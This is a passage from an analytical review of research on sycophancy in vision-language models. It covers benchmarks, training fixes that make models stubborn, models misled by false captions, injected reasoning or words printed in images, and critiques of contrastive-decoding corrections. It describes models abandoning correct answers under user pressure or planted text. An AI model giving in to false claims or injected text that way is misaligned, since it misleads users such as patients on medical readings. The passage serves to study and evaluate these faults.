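Checking answers alone would have caught nearly all the sycophancy that Islam and colleagues measured. The sycophancy rates for reasoning and for answers differed by an average of only 1.4 percentage points in the single-turn version and 0.8 in the multi-turn version. Cases where the reasoning trace conceded but the answer stayed correct did not exceed 3.3% for any model. Islam and colleagues argue that evaluators need to examine the reasoning as well as the answer, but these figures make that seem less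 urgent.

Another experiment tested whether the reasoning drives the answer or the answer drives the reasoning. In cases where a model had given in to all five kinds of pressure, the researchers replaced its pressured reasoning with the correct reasoning the same model had written without pressure. They kept the image and the user's false claim, and let the model produce only the final answer. Three of the five models allowed this substitution.

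On MathVision, the set of math problems, restoring the reasoning recovered the correct answer in 79.2% of cases. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.2 recovered almost all of their correct answers, and GPT-5.4 Mini recovered about half. On the pathology slides, the same change recovered the correct answer in only 31.4% of cases.

The mathematical result shows that these models usually follow a finished derivation even when a user contradicts it. It tells us less about how the sycophancy arose, because a worked solution generally ends by stating its result, and a model could get the answer by copying the last line. The pathology result suggests that when there is little to derive, having already described the slide doesn't keep a model from changing its answer. Reading an expiry date is probably closer to the pathology case, since the only step before the comparison is the reading itself.

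Plain statements were the hardest to undo. Recovery was 24.6 points lower for them than for the other four kinds of pressure.

### Making a model firmer can make it stubborn

A developer could eliminate sycophancy by training a model never to change its answer. To detect this, the MM-SY experiments also measure how often a model accepts a true correction after getting a question wrong. The table shows the results of Li and colleagues' attempts to reduce sycophancy in LLaVA-1.5. The last column, the difference between the two rates, roughly indicates whether the model could tell true corrections from false ones.

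| Version of LLaVA-1.5 | Accepts false correction (%) | Accepts true correction (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.6 | 98.6 | 4.0 |
| Prompt telling it to be confident | 86.8 | 88.2 | 1.4 |
| More attention to the image in upper layers | 64.4 | 67.0 | 2.6 |
| Training on example dialogues | 25.4 | 42.1 | 16.7 |
| Preference training | 5.4 | 1.7 | −3.7 |

Preference training, which raises the probability of a preferred response over a rejected one, almost eliminated sycophancy. But the resulting model also rejected 98% of true corrections, even though the training data included examples in which accepting the correction was the preferred response. The prompt and the attention change made the model less likely to accept corrections, whether true or false. Only the example dialogues clearly improved its ability to distinguish true corrections from false ones, and that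 version still accepted a quarter of the false ones.

The difference measures discernment imperfectly, because the two rates come from different questions. A model can receive a true correction only on questions it got wrong, which were about 15% of the total and presumably the harder ones. The experiment also covers only one old model. Still, it shows why a sycophancy rate by itself is a poor target. In the medicine packet example, the preference-trained version would stick to March when the user wrongly says August, but if it had misread the date as August, it would also reject her correct reading of March and tell her that an expired medicine is in date.

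### Do models that hallucinate less give in more?

In *To Agree or To Be Right?*, Aranya and Desai (2026) claim a different trade-off, which appears when models are compared with each other. They tested six open models with seven to eight billion parameters, three of them specialised in medicine, on 1,151 questions about medical images. They found that the models least prone to hallucination were the most sycophantic. Qwen3-VL-8B had the best hallucination score on all three sets of questions but never withstood pressure. IDEFICS2 withstood 30% of the challenges on VQA-RAD, more than any other model, but had a much worse hallucination score.

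Across the 18 combinations of model and test, the rank correlation between the two measures was −0.53, which is statistically significant. But this counts each model three times. With one average per model, the correlation was −0.49 and no longer significant. LLaVA-1.5 also did badly on both measures, which doesn't fit the trade-off.

On VQA-RAD, the rank correlation between the raw share of challenges each model withstood and its hallucination score, calculated from the published results, is 0.37. A positive value supports the trade-off here, because it means that models with worse hallucination scores tended to withstand more pressure. The result depends heavily on one model: without LLaVA-1.5, the correlation rises to 0.90.

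The two published measures also share an ingredient. For hallucination, Aranya and Desai compare the model's token scores for a slightly blurred image, $\ell_{\text{weak}}$, with those for a heavily blurred one, $\ell_{\text{dist}}$:

$$\text{L-VASE} = H\big(\text{softmax}(1.5\,\ell_{\text{weak}} - 0.5\,\ell_{\text{dist}})\big)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. A model that puts nearly all its probability on one token gets a low score, which counts as good, whether or not that token is correct. For sycophancy, they weight each surrender by the model's original confidence $c_i$:

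$$\text{CCS} = \frac{1}{3N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{p=1}^{3} c_i \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{the model gave in to pressure } p \text{ on question } i]$$

$N$ is the number of questions that the model first answered correctly, and the three kinds of pressure are an expert's disagreement, a panel's consensus and a citation of guidelines. A confident model therefore tends to score well on hallucination and badly on sycophancy. On VQA-RAD, Qwen3-VL gave in to 100% of the challenges and LLaVA-1.5 to more than 99%. Yet their sycophancy scores were 0.92 and 0.75, almost exactly their average confidence levels, so the gap between the scores came from confidence alone.

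There is a case for the weighting, since dropping a confident diagnosis looks worse than dropping a doubtful one. But confidence isn't always a good reason to hold firm. Suppose a model is 91% sure of a yes-or-no answer, and is right that often. It then hears that five certified radiologists unanimously disagree. If such panels are right 99% of the time, and their errors have nothing to do with the model's, the probability that the model is right is

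$$\frac{0.91 \times 0.01}{0.91 \times 0.01 + 0.09 \times 0.99} \approx 9\%$$

So deferring would be sensible if the panel existed. The model's fault in this test is that it takes an unverifiable claim about a panel at face value. Aranya and Desai recognise that resistance alone isn't a virtue. Ideally, they say, the model would look at the image again and change its answer only if the image warrants it.

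Results from larger models are evidence against a general trade-off. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most accurate models on PENDULUM and the least affected by wrong hints, and the five reasoning models that Islam and colleagues tested showed the same tendency in the single-turn version. Within families of older open models, larger versions sometimes gave in more than smaller ones. In MM-SY, the 7-billion-parameter version of InternLM-XComposer2 gave in more than the 1.8-billion version for every tone. The 26-billion version of InternVL-1.5 gave in more than the 2-billion version to mild requests but less to forceful ones.

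The medical study shows that good results on one fault don't guarantee good results on another, so a buyer has to test for both. In the clearest example, Hong and Quan found that Qwen3-VL-8B almost always declined to answer from a black image but gave in to every false medical claim.

### Some of the effect depends on where the words stand

In *Position, Not Provenance* (July 2026), Bhowal and Mahanta question whether a model that follows false text is deferring to anybody. They tested two medical models, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, on VQA-RAD. They had each model explain its answer, changed one clinical detail in the explanation, such as whether a mass was present, and gave the altered text back with the same image. They counted how often the model adopted the answer that the altered text implied.

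They gave the text back to the model either in the prompt, labeled "Evidence" with an instruction to trust it, or where the model's own reasoning would normally be, so that the model continued from it. LLaVA-Med adopted the false answer 33.3% of the time when the text was in the prompt and 73.5% when it took the place of the model's reasoning. For MedGemma, the rates were 55.9% and 61.6%.

To test whether the text's supposed author mattered, they removed the instruction to trust the text and varied only its label. This table shows the percentage of answers that changed.

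| Label on the same false text | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|
| "Evidence" | 38.0 | 46.9 |
| A senior radiologist's note | 26.8 | 46.1 |
| A medical student's note | 25.3 | 42.5 |
| The model's own earlier finding | 18.4 | 45.9 |

Deference to people doesn't seem to explain the effect, since it should have given the senior radiologist much more influence than the student. The difference between the two was too small to distinguish from chance in LLaVA-Med and under four points in MedGemma. Text with no named author affected LLaVA-Med most. That fits the finding that a plain statement is more persuasive than one that mentions the speaker's conviction or authority, although the labels made little difference in MedGemma.

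This is a good reason not to read every changed answer as an attempt to please, but it doesn't rule out sycophancy. Removing the instruction to trust the text lowered MedGemma's rate by 9 points, so some of its compliance came from that instruction. The removal made no clear difference in LLaVA-Med. Bhowal and Mahanta also see their results as reproducing the trade-off between grounding and agreement, so their paper doesn't straightforwardly rebut it. For a patient, a wrong answer caused by the position of a sentence is also no better than one caused by sycophancy.

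The image did little to stop false text from changing the models' answers. When the researchers replaced it with a grey rectangle, the rate at which false text changed the answer rose by only 2.4 points for LLaVA-Med and 12.4 for MedGemma. LLaVA-Med answered only 57% of the yes-or-no questions correctly to begin with, so it may have had little visual evidence to weigh against the text.

MedGemma's results also show how much a rate can depend on the wording of a test. On VQA-RAD, the model gave in 99.8% of the time when Aranya and Desai told it that a senior radiologist disagreed and asked it to reconsider. In Bhowal and Mahanta's experiment, a false note under a senior radiologist's name changed 46.1% of its answers. The two teams used different selections of questions, and only Aranya and Desai explicitly asked the model to reconsider, so neither figure can be treated as MedGemma's general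 sycophancy rate.

### False captions and borrowed reasoning

Many products add a caption, a file description, notes from an earlier step or other text to a picture before the model gets it. The model can follow this text when it is wrong, even though there is no user to please.

In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) at Apple tested whether models keep to the image when the text is false. They used five open models that other developers had trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B with reinforcement learning, and four commercial models: o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The questions covered basic visual skills such as counting and judging positions. In one condition, a misleading caption before the question pointed to a wrong option. In another, the model continued from a false statement placed at the start of its reasoning.

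Both changes substantially lowered the accuracy of the open models. Adding "but I could be wrong" to the caption restored some of the lost accuracy. Correct captions raised accuracy, and adding the same disclaimer to them lowered it. So the models were using the captions and giving them less weight when they included the disclaimer. False captions from other software will rarely include such a warning.

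The commercial models lost less accuracy, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best. They often detected the conflict between caption and picture but didn't resolve it consistently. In one case, a model reinterpreted a cooler as a "bucket" to match the caption. The comparison is less exact when the false statement is placed at the start of the reasoning. Outsiders can't insert text into a commercial model's reasoning, so Zhao and colleagues at Apple had to instruct these models to begin with the false statement, and a model can more easily depart from an instruction than from words already in its trace.

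Models were more likely to abandon a correct answer after seeing a misleading caption if they had assigned it a lower probability without a caption. For the five open models, this probability predicted whether the model would keep its answer with a score between 0.64 and 0.73, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. That lends some support to the idea that guesses account for part of the sycophancy measured in tests, but in many cases a model had the right answer with some confidence and still abandoned it.

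To reach the right answer with a consistent trace, a model has to correct the false start to the reasoning in writing. If it follows the false start, its trace is consistent but its answer is wrong, and if it silently ignores the mistake, its trace contradicts its correct answer. Among the open models, those that kept the most accuracy had the most contradictory traces, and their traces contained contradictions even without any false text. A user checking such a trace would find the error and distrust a correct answer.

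The Apple team then tried to correct this fault through training. During reinforcement learning, 40% of the spatial and counting questions came with added text, which was equally often a correct caption, a wrong caption, a correct start to the reasoning or a wrong start. The team included correct text so that the model couldn't succeed by rejecting all added text, a problem LLaVA-1.5 developed after preference training.

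With this training, accuracy under misleading captions came close to normal accuracy. False reasoning remained a bigger problem, perhaps because models strongly tend to continue a line of thought they appear to have started. The training also didn't stop the traces from drifting away from the answers. A reward for consistency did, but combining it with the extra text made training unstable and added little robustness. Better training can therefore teach a model to discount a bad caption, but the training has to target the specific fault, and fixing one form of the fault doesn't fix the others.

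### Words printed in the picture

An operator could reduce the risk from captions by leaving them out. Text inside the picture is harder to deal with because the assistant often needs it, as with the expiry date on the packet, the labels on a chart or the patient's name on a scan. An assistant instructed to ignore all writing in images couldn't report the packet's expiry date.

Printed words can mislead by stating something false, as when a shop covers the original date with a sticker showing a later one. They can also be instructions to the reader. A person sees at once that a sentence on a sticker is part of the scene and not a request from the user, but a model that receives image and words as one sequence of tokens has to learn that distinction in training.

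MM-SY, PENDULUM and the Apple experiments all put the false words in the prompt, and an operator can't tell from their rates how often a false label would mislead an assistant. She could find out by photographing the same packets with and without an added sticker, and by including some correct stickers.

Some precautions make sense whatever the rate turns out to be. The app can show an enlarged picture of the date beside the answer, so that the user can see whether the date came from the manufacturer's print or a sticker. If the assistant can also send messages or place orders, the app can require the user's approval before the assistant acts on anything it has read in a photograph.

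### Questions that assume something untrue

A user can mislead an assistant with a question alone, for example by asking when the second bottle expires when the photograph shows only one. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models, including o3 and GPT-4o, on requests with a flaw that the model has to notice for itself: a reference to a missing object, contradictory facts, an ambiguous reference, or an action that can't be carried out. The models often went along with the request without mentioning the problem.

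When the researchers prompted the models explicitly about such flaws, the models could often identify them. Yan and colleagues conclude that the models have the necessary ability but suppress it to comply. A simpler explanation is also possible, which is that the models didn't check for flaws until a prompt suggested there might be one. A model that counts the bottles correctly when asked to count them may never have checked the number when the question was about a date. The outcome for the user is the same, but the remedy differs. A model that detects a flaw without mentioning it needs encouragement to report it, while a model that doesn't check needs a step that makes it check. Requiring the model to ask a clarifying question, one of the run-time measures the team tried, could help in both cases.

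Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Psychoanalytic Perspective on VLM Behaviour*, tried to separate these explanations with questions that offer only flawed options, for instance about an object's colour and position. If a model chose one, they repeated the question and added, "Is there any mistake in the first question?" They then repeated both parts with an instruction not to be sycophantic. They classed a model as trusting the question too much if it denied the mistake both times, and as sycophantic if it admitted the mistake only after the instruction. If it chose a flawed option but admitted the mistake both times, they classed it as a weaker case of sycophancy.

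On this scheme, larger models were mostly more sycophantic but less likely to accept a flawed question. The labels are debatable. A model that changes its answer because the user says "don't be sycophantic" may just be following the latest instruction, and a model that picks an option while pointing out the mistake has given the user a useful warning. Sycophancy increased with size only when Liu and colleagues included these weaker cases. With those cases counted, a large model that answers "neither date is right, but August is closer" could score worse than a small one that confidently answers "August".

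A test should include ordinary questions as well as trap questions, for the same reason that it should include true corrections as well as false ones. An assistant that objected to every question would pass a test made only of traps, but it would be tiresome to use on a packet with nothing wrong in it.

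## Do run-time corrections remove the fault?

When a user adds "it's good until August, isn't it?" to a question, the remark changes the scores the model gives to possible next tokens. An operator with access to those scores can compute them with and without the remark and try to subtract the difference. Contrastive decoding applies this idea to many kinds of error, and Zhao and colleagues apply it to sycophancy. Papers proposing these methods usually report an improvement, but two groups of critics argue that most of the improvement is unrelated to the subtraction.

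### Subtracting a misleading run

The normal run uses the real picture and question, and the misleading run uses a version meant to bring out the error. If $z(y)$ and $z^*(y)$ are the scores of token $y$ in the two runs, the corrected score is

$$z_{\text{cd}}(y) = (1 + \alpha)\, z(y) - \alpha\, z^*(y)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, writes the same rule as the normal score plus $\alpha$ times the gap between the runs. After softmax, this becomes

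$$p_{\text{cd}}(y) \propto p(y) \left( \frac{p(y)}{p^*(y)} \right)^{\alpha}$$

so a token gains if the normal run makes it more probable than the misleading run does.

Suppose a blurred packet reads 03, but the model scores 8 at 2.0 and 3 at 1.5 for the second digit. When noise is added to the photograph, the 8 stays at 2.0, because the model would predict an 8 even without seeing the digit, and the 3 drops to 0. At strength 1, the correction doubles each original score and subtracts the score with noise. This gives $2 \times 2.0 - 2.0 = 2.0$ for the 8 and $2 \times 1.5 - 0 = 3.0$ for the 3, so the model now writes the correct digit.

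Subtraction can also promote nonsense. A letter Q that scored −6 in the normal run and −16 in the misleading one would end up with 4 and beat both digits. Most methods therefore add a plausibility filter, which keeps a token only if

$$p(y) \ge \beta \max_w p(w)$$

in the normal run. At the common setting of $\beta = 0.1$, a token needs at least a tenth of the leading token's probability. On a yes-or-no question, the filter removes the weaker answer whenever the model is more than about 91% sure of the other one.

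The variants differ in how they produce the misleading run. Visual contrastive decoding adds random noise to the picture. *Lost in Contrast* (2026) also lists a method that removes the picture.

Instruction contrastive decoding leaves the image unchanged and puts a misleading role, such as "You are a confused object detector", before the question. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024) found in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models with Instruction Contrastive Decoding* that such prefixes made a model invent more objects, especially ones that often appear together. Their formula subtracts the misleading scores from the normal ones without first amplifying the normal ones. When the two sets of scores agree, this flattens the probabilities, whereas the standard formula leaves them unchanged.

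In self-introspective decoding, the misleading run keeps only the few image tokens that received the least attention in the early layers of the language model. *Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal LLMs with Layer Contrastive Decoding* (Tong, Xia and Zhou, 2025) instead gives the misleading run features from the first layer of the vision encoder, which capture little more than edges and colours. *CRoPS* (2026) subtracts several misleading runs at once, because one run may not bring out every source of error.

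### Subtracting the user's opinion

In the method of Zhao and colleagues, the neutral rewording $x_n$ supplies the normal run and the user's own wording $x_l$ the misleading one, with the same picture in both:

$$p_{\text{cd}}(y) = \text{softmax}\big( (1+\alpha)\, z(y \mid x_n, v) - \alpha\, z(y \mid x_l, v) \big)$$

Here $v$ is the picture. For a yes-or-no question, we need only track the log-odds, which are the score of "yes" minus the score of "no".

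Suppose there is a dog in the picture and the user says there isn't. The log-odds of the model answering "yes" are +0.4 (a 60% probability) with the neutral question and −1.0 (27%) with the user's wording. At strength 1, the corrected log-odds are $2 \times 0.4 - (-1.0) = +1.8$, which raises the probability of "yes" to 86%.

Now suppose the dog is half hidden behind a sofa and the user correctly says it's there. The neutral question gives −0.2 (45%) and the user's wording gives +1.0 (73%). The corrected value is $2 \times (-0.2) - 1.0 = -1.4$, which lowers the probability of "yes", the right answer, to 20%. Rewriting alone would also have favoured "no", but only slightly.

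In both cases, the subtraction moves the answer further from the user's suggestion than it would have been if she had said nothing. The formula does not distinguish between a user who is right and one who is wrong.

The method also adjusts its strength to the question:

$$\alpha_{\text{dyn}} = \alpha_0 + \lambda_\alpha \cdot \text{JSD}(p_l \,\|\, p_n)$$

JSD, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. The more the user's remark changes the model's answer, the more strongly the method counteracts the change. But a large change is also desirable when a knowledgeable user corrects a mistake. The plausibility filter also adapts, removing more tokens when the model is confident.

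Finally, a classifier rates the emotional intensity of the user's wording as a number $s$ between 0 and 1, and the method rescales the probabilities:

$$p_{\text{final}}(y) = \frac{p_{\text{cd}}(y)\,(1 - \gamma s)}{Z}$$

As printed in the preprint, this step has no effect. The factor $1 - \gamma s$ is the same for every token, so it equals $Z$, the term that makes the probabilities add up to one, and the two cancel. Elsewhere the paper describes the step as acting on the scores instead. That would flatten the probabilities, as a higher temperature does, but the most likely token would remain the most likely. The ablations, which remove parts of the method to see what each contributes, do not test this step separately.

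### How much the rewriting does by itself

Zhao and colleagues tested five open models on questions with false hints. On the random version of POPE, Qwen-VL's accuracy was 89.8% with neutral questions, 52.3% with false hints, and 88.1% with false hints and the correction. The correction recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy, but a rewriter that deleted the hint would achieve the same without any contrast.

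The paper's nearest test of this is a variant called "prompt engineering only". On adversarial questions, Qwen-VL's F1 was 10.6 with false hints, 77.4 with this variant and 84.3 with the full method. Changing the prompt therefore produced about 67 of the 74 points gained. The remaining seven could come from the contrast or the filter, because the comparison used sampling. The paper does not include rewriting with greedy decoding, which would help separate the two.

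The method often scored higher than the same model did on neutral questions, which the paper presents as a strength. When the researchers replaced the rewritten questions with the original neutral ones, the corrected score on adversarial questions was 0.7 to 4.1 points above the plain neutral score for all five models. Removing the effect of a hint can't explain why a model scores higher than it does with no hint.

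One explanation is that the hints reveal the answers. Every hint in this test is false, so a program could score 100% without a picture by contradicting the hint. The contrast does a weaker version of this. Suppose there is no dog, the neutral question gives +0.2 (wrongly "yes"), and a false hint raises that to +1.0. The corrected value is $0.4 - 1.0 = -0.6$, which is a correct "no". The method succeeded without any new visual information because it moved the score away from a hint that was bound to be wrong.

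If this effect were large, true hints should reduce accuracy by a similar amount. Zhao and colleagues tested true hints on four models and report that accuracy mostly held up, with minor drops. That is reassuring, although a gain from the filter could hide some of the loss.

Their results on MME, a broader test of visual skills, suggest that the filter matters. Accuracy on neutral questions rose from 63% to 80% with the correction. If the rewriter leaves a neutral question as it is, the two runs are identical and the contrast cancels, since $(1+\alpha)z - \alpha z = z$, so only the filter can change the answers. The uncorrected scores were also oddly low, at 45% for whether an object exists and 20% for its colour, so the correction may have fixed the form of the answers more than their content.

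On RealworldQA, a test about everyday scenes, recovery was less complete. The last column gives the share of the lost accuracy that came back.

| Model | Neutral question (%) | False hint (%) | False hint, corrected (%) | Loss recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | 52.1 | 10.7 | 51.8 | 99 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 56.9 | 42.2 | 54.5 | 84 |
| CogVLM2 | 63.7 | 9.2 | 47.7 | 71 |
| InternVL-1.5 | 59.1 | 40.8 | 50.7 | 54 |
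| mPLUG-Owl2.1 | 55.7 | 32.2 | 42.8 | 45 |

No model beat its neutral score here. That fits the idea that false hints gave away answers on POPE, because ruling out one of several options helps much less than ruling out one of two. On ScienceQA, which also has several options, the paper marks four corrected scores as improvements over neutral, but three of them are lower than neutral. InternVL-1.5, for example, scored 80.3% after correction and 84.1% with neutral questions.

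The correction reportedly increased the time per question by 20% to 37%. This looks low for a method that runs the model twice and writes a new question, so an operator should time it on her own requests. She may not need a rewriter. A medicine app can send a fixed question, such as "What expiry date is printed on this packet?", whatever the user has typed, and then consider the user's remark if the print is illegible.

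### A push towards "yes"

In *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (April 2025), Yin, Si and Wang challenged the image, instruction and internal-token variants. They first ran LLaVA-1.5-7B with greedy decoding on POPE questions about photographs from the MSCOCO and GQA collections. The table gives accuracy and the share of "yes" answers as percentages.

| Method | MSCOCO random: accuracy | "Yes" | GQA adversarial: accuracy | "Yes" |
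|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, no correction | 87.1 | 39.2 | 80.9 | 54.0 |
| Image contrast | 88.6 | 46.4 | 78.0 | 63.3 |
| Internal-token contrast | 87.9 | 42.3 | 79.9 | 57.8 |
| Noisy picture by itself | 76.7 | 28.2 | 71.5 | 41.3 |

The correct answer is "yes" for half of the questions. Both corrections made the model say "yes" more often on both sets of photographs. This improved accuracy on MSCOCO, where the model had said "yes" too rarely, and lowered it on GQA, where the model already said "yes" too often.

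The last row shows why. The noise hid objects, so the model mostly answered "no", and subtracting a run that leans towards "no" pushes the result towards "yes". The noise was supposed to make the model fall back on its expectations and invent objects. In one example, the model wrongly counted four uncut fruits in a clear picture. As the noise increased, it counted three, then two, then none, but the corrected answer was still four.

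Yin and colleagues then built two sham corrections. One added "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt, and the other changed the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" were close. On the random MSCOCO questions, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 87.6% with the first, 89.6% with the second, and 88.6% with the image contrast.

Saying "no" too often is a different fault from hallucination, and moving the model's threshold can correct it. An invented object on POPE is a false "yes", so moving the threshold to produce more "yes" answers makes this error more common. An operator also can't tell which way to move the threshold without knowing how often "yes" is the correct answer to her users' questions.

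The corrections did no better outside POPE. Again with greedy decoding, 21.6% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions mentioned at least one invented object without a correction, compared with 25.4% with the image contrast and 24.9% with the internal-token contrast.

### Sampling that turns into greedy decoding

Many papers report gains for contrastive decoding over ordinary sampling. Yin and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to the plausibility filter. In their example, the model is asked whether a picture contains a mobile phone, which it doesn't, and gives "yes" a probability of 8.8% and "no" 91.2%. Sampling would produce the wrong answer about one time in 11. The filter removes "yes" because 8.8% is less than a tenth of 91.2%, so the model always answers "no", as it would with greedy decoding.

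To measure this, they applied the filter to sampling without any contrast. In their results, the filter alone gave an average gain of 1.4 points over three models and the three versions of POPE on GQA photographs, compared with 2.0 for the full image method, 1.2 for the internal-token method and 0.9 for the instruction method. The filter matches or beats two of the three methods. It accounts for about 70% of the image method's gain, so the claim that it explains nearly all of the improvement is too strong for that method.

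Greedy decoding scores higher than all of these corrections. On the adversarial GQA questions, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 75.1% with sampling, 76.4% with sampling and the image contrast, and 80.9% with greedy decoding and no correction. Turning off sampling therefore raised the score more than four times as much as adding the contrast did, and it requires only one run of the model.

### Replacing the correction with random noise

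In July 2026, Bendre and colleagues took the criticism further by asking whether the correction depends at all on whether the model is hallucinating. They ran LLaVA-1.5-7B on 9,000 POPE questions and compared about 260 hallucinated "yes" answers with 3,453 correct ones.

A useful correction would lower the log-odds of "yes" for hallucinations and leave them unchanged for correct answers. The image contrast raised them for both, by an average of 3.3 for hallucinations and 3.6 for correct answers, and moved 96.5% of the hallucinations further towards "yes". In random pairs of one hallucination and one correct answer, the hallucination shifted less towards "yes" 52% of the time, where chance is 50%. This figure was 64% for the instruction contrast and 69% for the internal-token contrast. But the internal-token contrast still pushed both groups towards "yes", and the instruction contrast's shifts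 were too small to change many answers.

The model had the information the correction needed. From the eighth layer on, a simple classifier could detect whether the object was in the picture using the model's internal states. But the misleading run contained much of the same information, so subtracting one run from the other largely cancelled it.

Adding the same constant to every question's log-odds worked better than any of the three methods. The best constant, 0.84, gave 86.9% accuracy, compared with 85.5% for greedy decoding and 85.9% for the best contrastive method. The researchers chose the constant using the same 9,000 questions on which they measured accuracy, but fitting a single number to that many questions can't have raised the result much. For the image method, replacing each question's shift with the method's average shift also raised accuracy, from 85.0% to 86.5%.

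They also tested free descriptions of 500 photographs. This table shows the percentage of captions with at least one invented object.

| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| Image contrast | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| Internal-token contrast | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Filter alone | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

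Differences of a point or two could be due to chance with this many photographs. But greedy decoding had the lowest rate for every model, and the filter without the contrast did better than both full methods on the two newer models.

The final experiment kept the filter but replaced the contrast with random numbers that had the same average and spread. The captions were no worse without the contrast. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the rate of flawed captions fell from 57.2% to 51.4% when random numbers replaced the image contrast, and from 51.8% to 51.5% when they replaced the internal-token contrast. This result holds whether or not each candidate token received its own random number, which the description doesn't make clear. If all candidates received the same one, it would cancel in the softmax, as Zhao and colleagues' sentiment factor does, and only the filter would have acted.

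One of their arguments is weaker because it relies on a biased sample. They report that the contrast raised the scores of most invented objects in the finished captions, but a token is more likely to appear in a caption if the contrast raised its score. Their wider count, which covers the ten leading candidates at every step, avoids much of this bias. In seven of nine combinations of model and method, the contrast moved the scores of real and invented objects in the same direction. The clearest exception was the internal-token method on LLaVA-1.5-7B, which raised the scores of 59% of the real objects and lowered the scores of 61% of the invented ones.

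Neither group of critics tested Zhao and colleagues' method, and part of the criticism doesn't apply to it. A user's remark has a definite effect on the scores, so subtracting that effect is unlikely to resemble random noise. The objection to sampled baselines and the filter does apply. Once the rewriter has removed the remark, the subtraction may have little left to correct.

### Claims to beat greedy decoding

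Newer methods try to answer these objections. Jiang, An and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion*, use three runs: one with the original picture, one that strengthens the regions relevant to the question, and one that adds noise to those regions. A separate vision-language model finds the regions. Their formula is

$$z_{\text{PND}} = z_{\text{orig}} + \alpha\, z_{\text{pos}} - \gamma\, z_{\text{neg}}$$

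where "pos" and "neg" stand for the strengthened and the noisy picture. This has a better chance of working than noise alone, because the second model contributes information about where to look. The paper reports an average gain of 6.4% in accuracy over greedy decoding.

However, its baseline looks more like sampling. The table compares LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on POPE across three papers and includes the layer-contrast method that Tong and colleagues tested with sampling.

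| Paper | Decoding | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | Sampling | 83.6 | 82.4 | 80.2 |
| Tong and colleagues | Sampling | 83.2 | 81.8 | 79.0 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Baseline, described as greedy | 83.0 | 81.6 | 78.5 |
| Yin and colleagues | Greedy | 87.1 | 85.8 | 83.6 |
| Tong and colleagues | Layer contrast | 85.8 | 84.3 | 82.1 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Three-run method | 87.3 | 86.1 | 84.0 |

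The three-run method scores 0.2 to 0.4 points above Yin and colleagues' greedy scores, and the layer contrast scores more than a point below them. Different prompts, software or photographs could account for some of these gaps, so the comparison doesn't prove that the baseline was sampled. It still shows that the claim needs a rerun in which the same team applies both decoding methods to the same questions.

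Some of the figures for the three-run method also don't fit together. When half of the correct answers are "yes", precision $P$ and recall $R$ determine the accuracy:

$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[ 1 + R\left(2 - \tfrac{1}{P}\right) \right]$$

On the random questions, the paper's precision of 98.3% and recall of 89.0% imply an accuracy of 93.7%, but it reports 87.3%. The baseline has a similar discrepancy. Missing answers or an uneven set of questions might explain these discrepancies. For another model, InstructBLIP-7B, the reported accuracy on the random questions is consistent with its precision and recall.

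The caption results offer somewhat better support. The share of captions with an invented object fell from 51% to 46% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 58% to 42% for InstructBLIP-7B. Qwen3-VL-2B, a newer model, gained only 0.7 points on adversarial POPE questions, so such a method may have less to correct in current models.

Tong and colleagues report their largest gains on models with very poor baselines. On the random questions, where guessing would give 50%, Molmo-7B scored 45.7% with ordinary sampling and 60.8% with the correction. A score below chance suggests a problem with the set-up, and a gain from that level is weak evidence of how much the correction would help a model that works properly. Their method also doubles the computation.

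### Zooming, voting and verifiers

Contrastive decoding reweights what the model has already extracted from the picture, while cropping can add detail using relatively few tokens. In the Gemma 4 example, the full photograph and a crop around the expiry date together use 560 image tokens at the standard limit. Raising the limit for the whole photograph to 1,120 tokens uses twice as many and leaves the digits less than half as tall as in the crop.

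That advantage depends on the model first finding the date in the small picture and then using the crop. The swapped-crop experiments on DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner give reason to doubt that models use the crop, and training for better crops didn't reliably raise accuracy. A fair test of zooming would therefore include wrong crops and a run with the same photograph at a higher token limit. Otherwise, an evaluator could attribute a gain to the choice of region when it came from extra training, extra tokens or a second attempt at the question.

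Voting means sampling several answers and returning the most common one. On the blurred packet, the model gave the correct 3 a probability of 67%, so five samples would produce a majority for the 3 about 80% of the time. Greedy decoding would return the 3 every time while generating one answer instead of five. For short answers like this, voting approaches greedy decoding as the number of samples grows, so comparing it with a single sampled answer would again exaggerate its benefit.

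Voting is easier to justify when the model reasons at length, because several different traces may lead to the right answer while the greedy trace contains a slip. It does not correct an error that all the samples share. In the example of the dog and the mistaken user, the user's wording lowered the probability of the correct answer, "yes", to 27%. A majority of five would be right only about 12% of the time, so voting would give the sycophantic answer more often than a single sample would. An operator could remove the user's remark before taking the votes, but should check whether one greedy answer to the neutral question does equally well.

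A verifier, such as a separate text-reading program, is useful only if it fails on different questions from the assistant. Suppose the assistant misreads the date on 10% of packets and the program misreads it on 5%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on only 0.5% of packets. If blur causes most of the errors in both, that figure could approach 5%, and their agreement would be much weaker evidence that the date is right.

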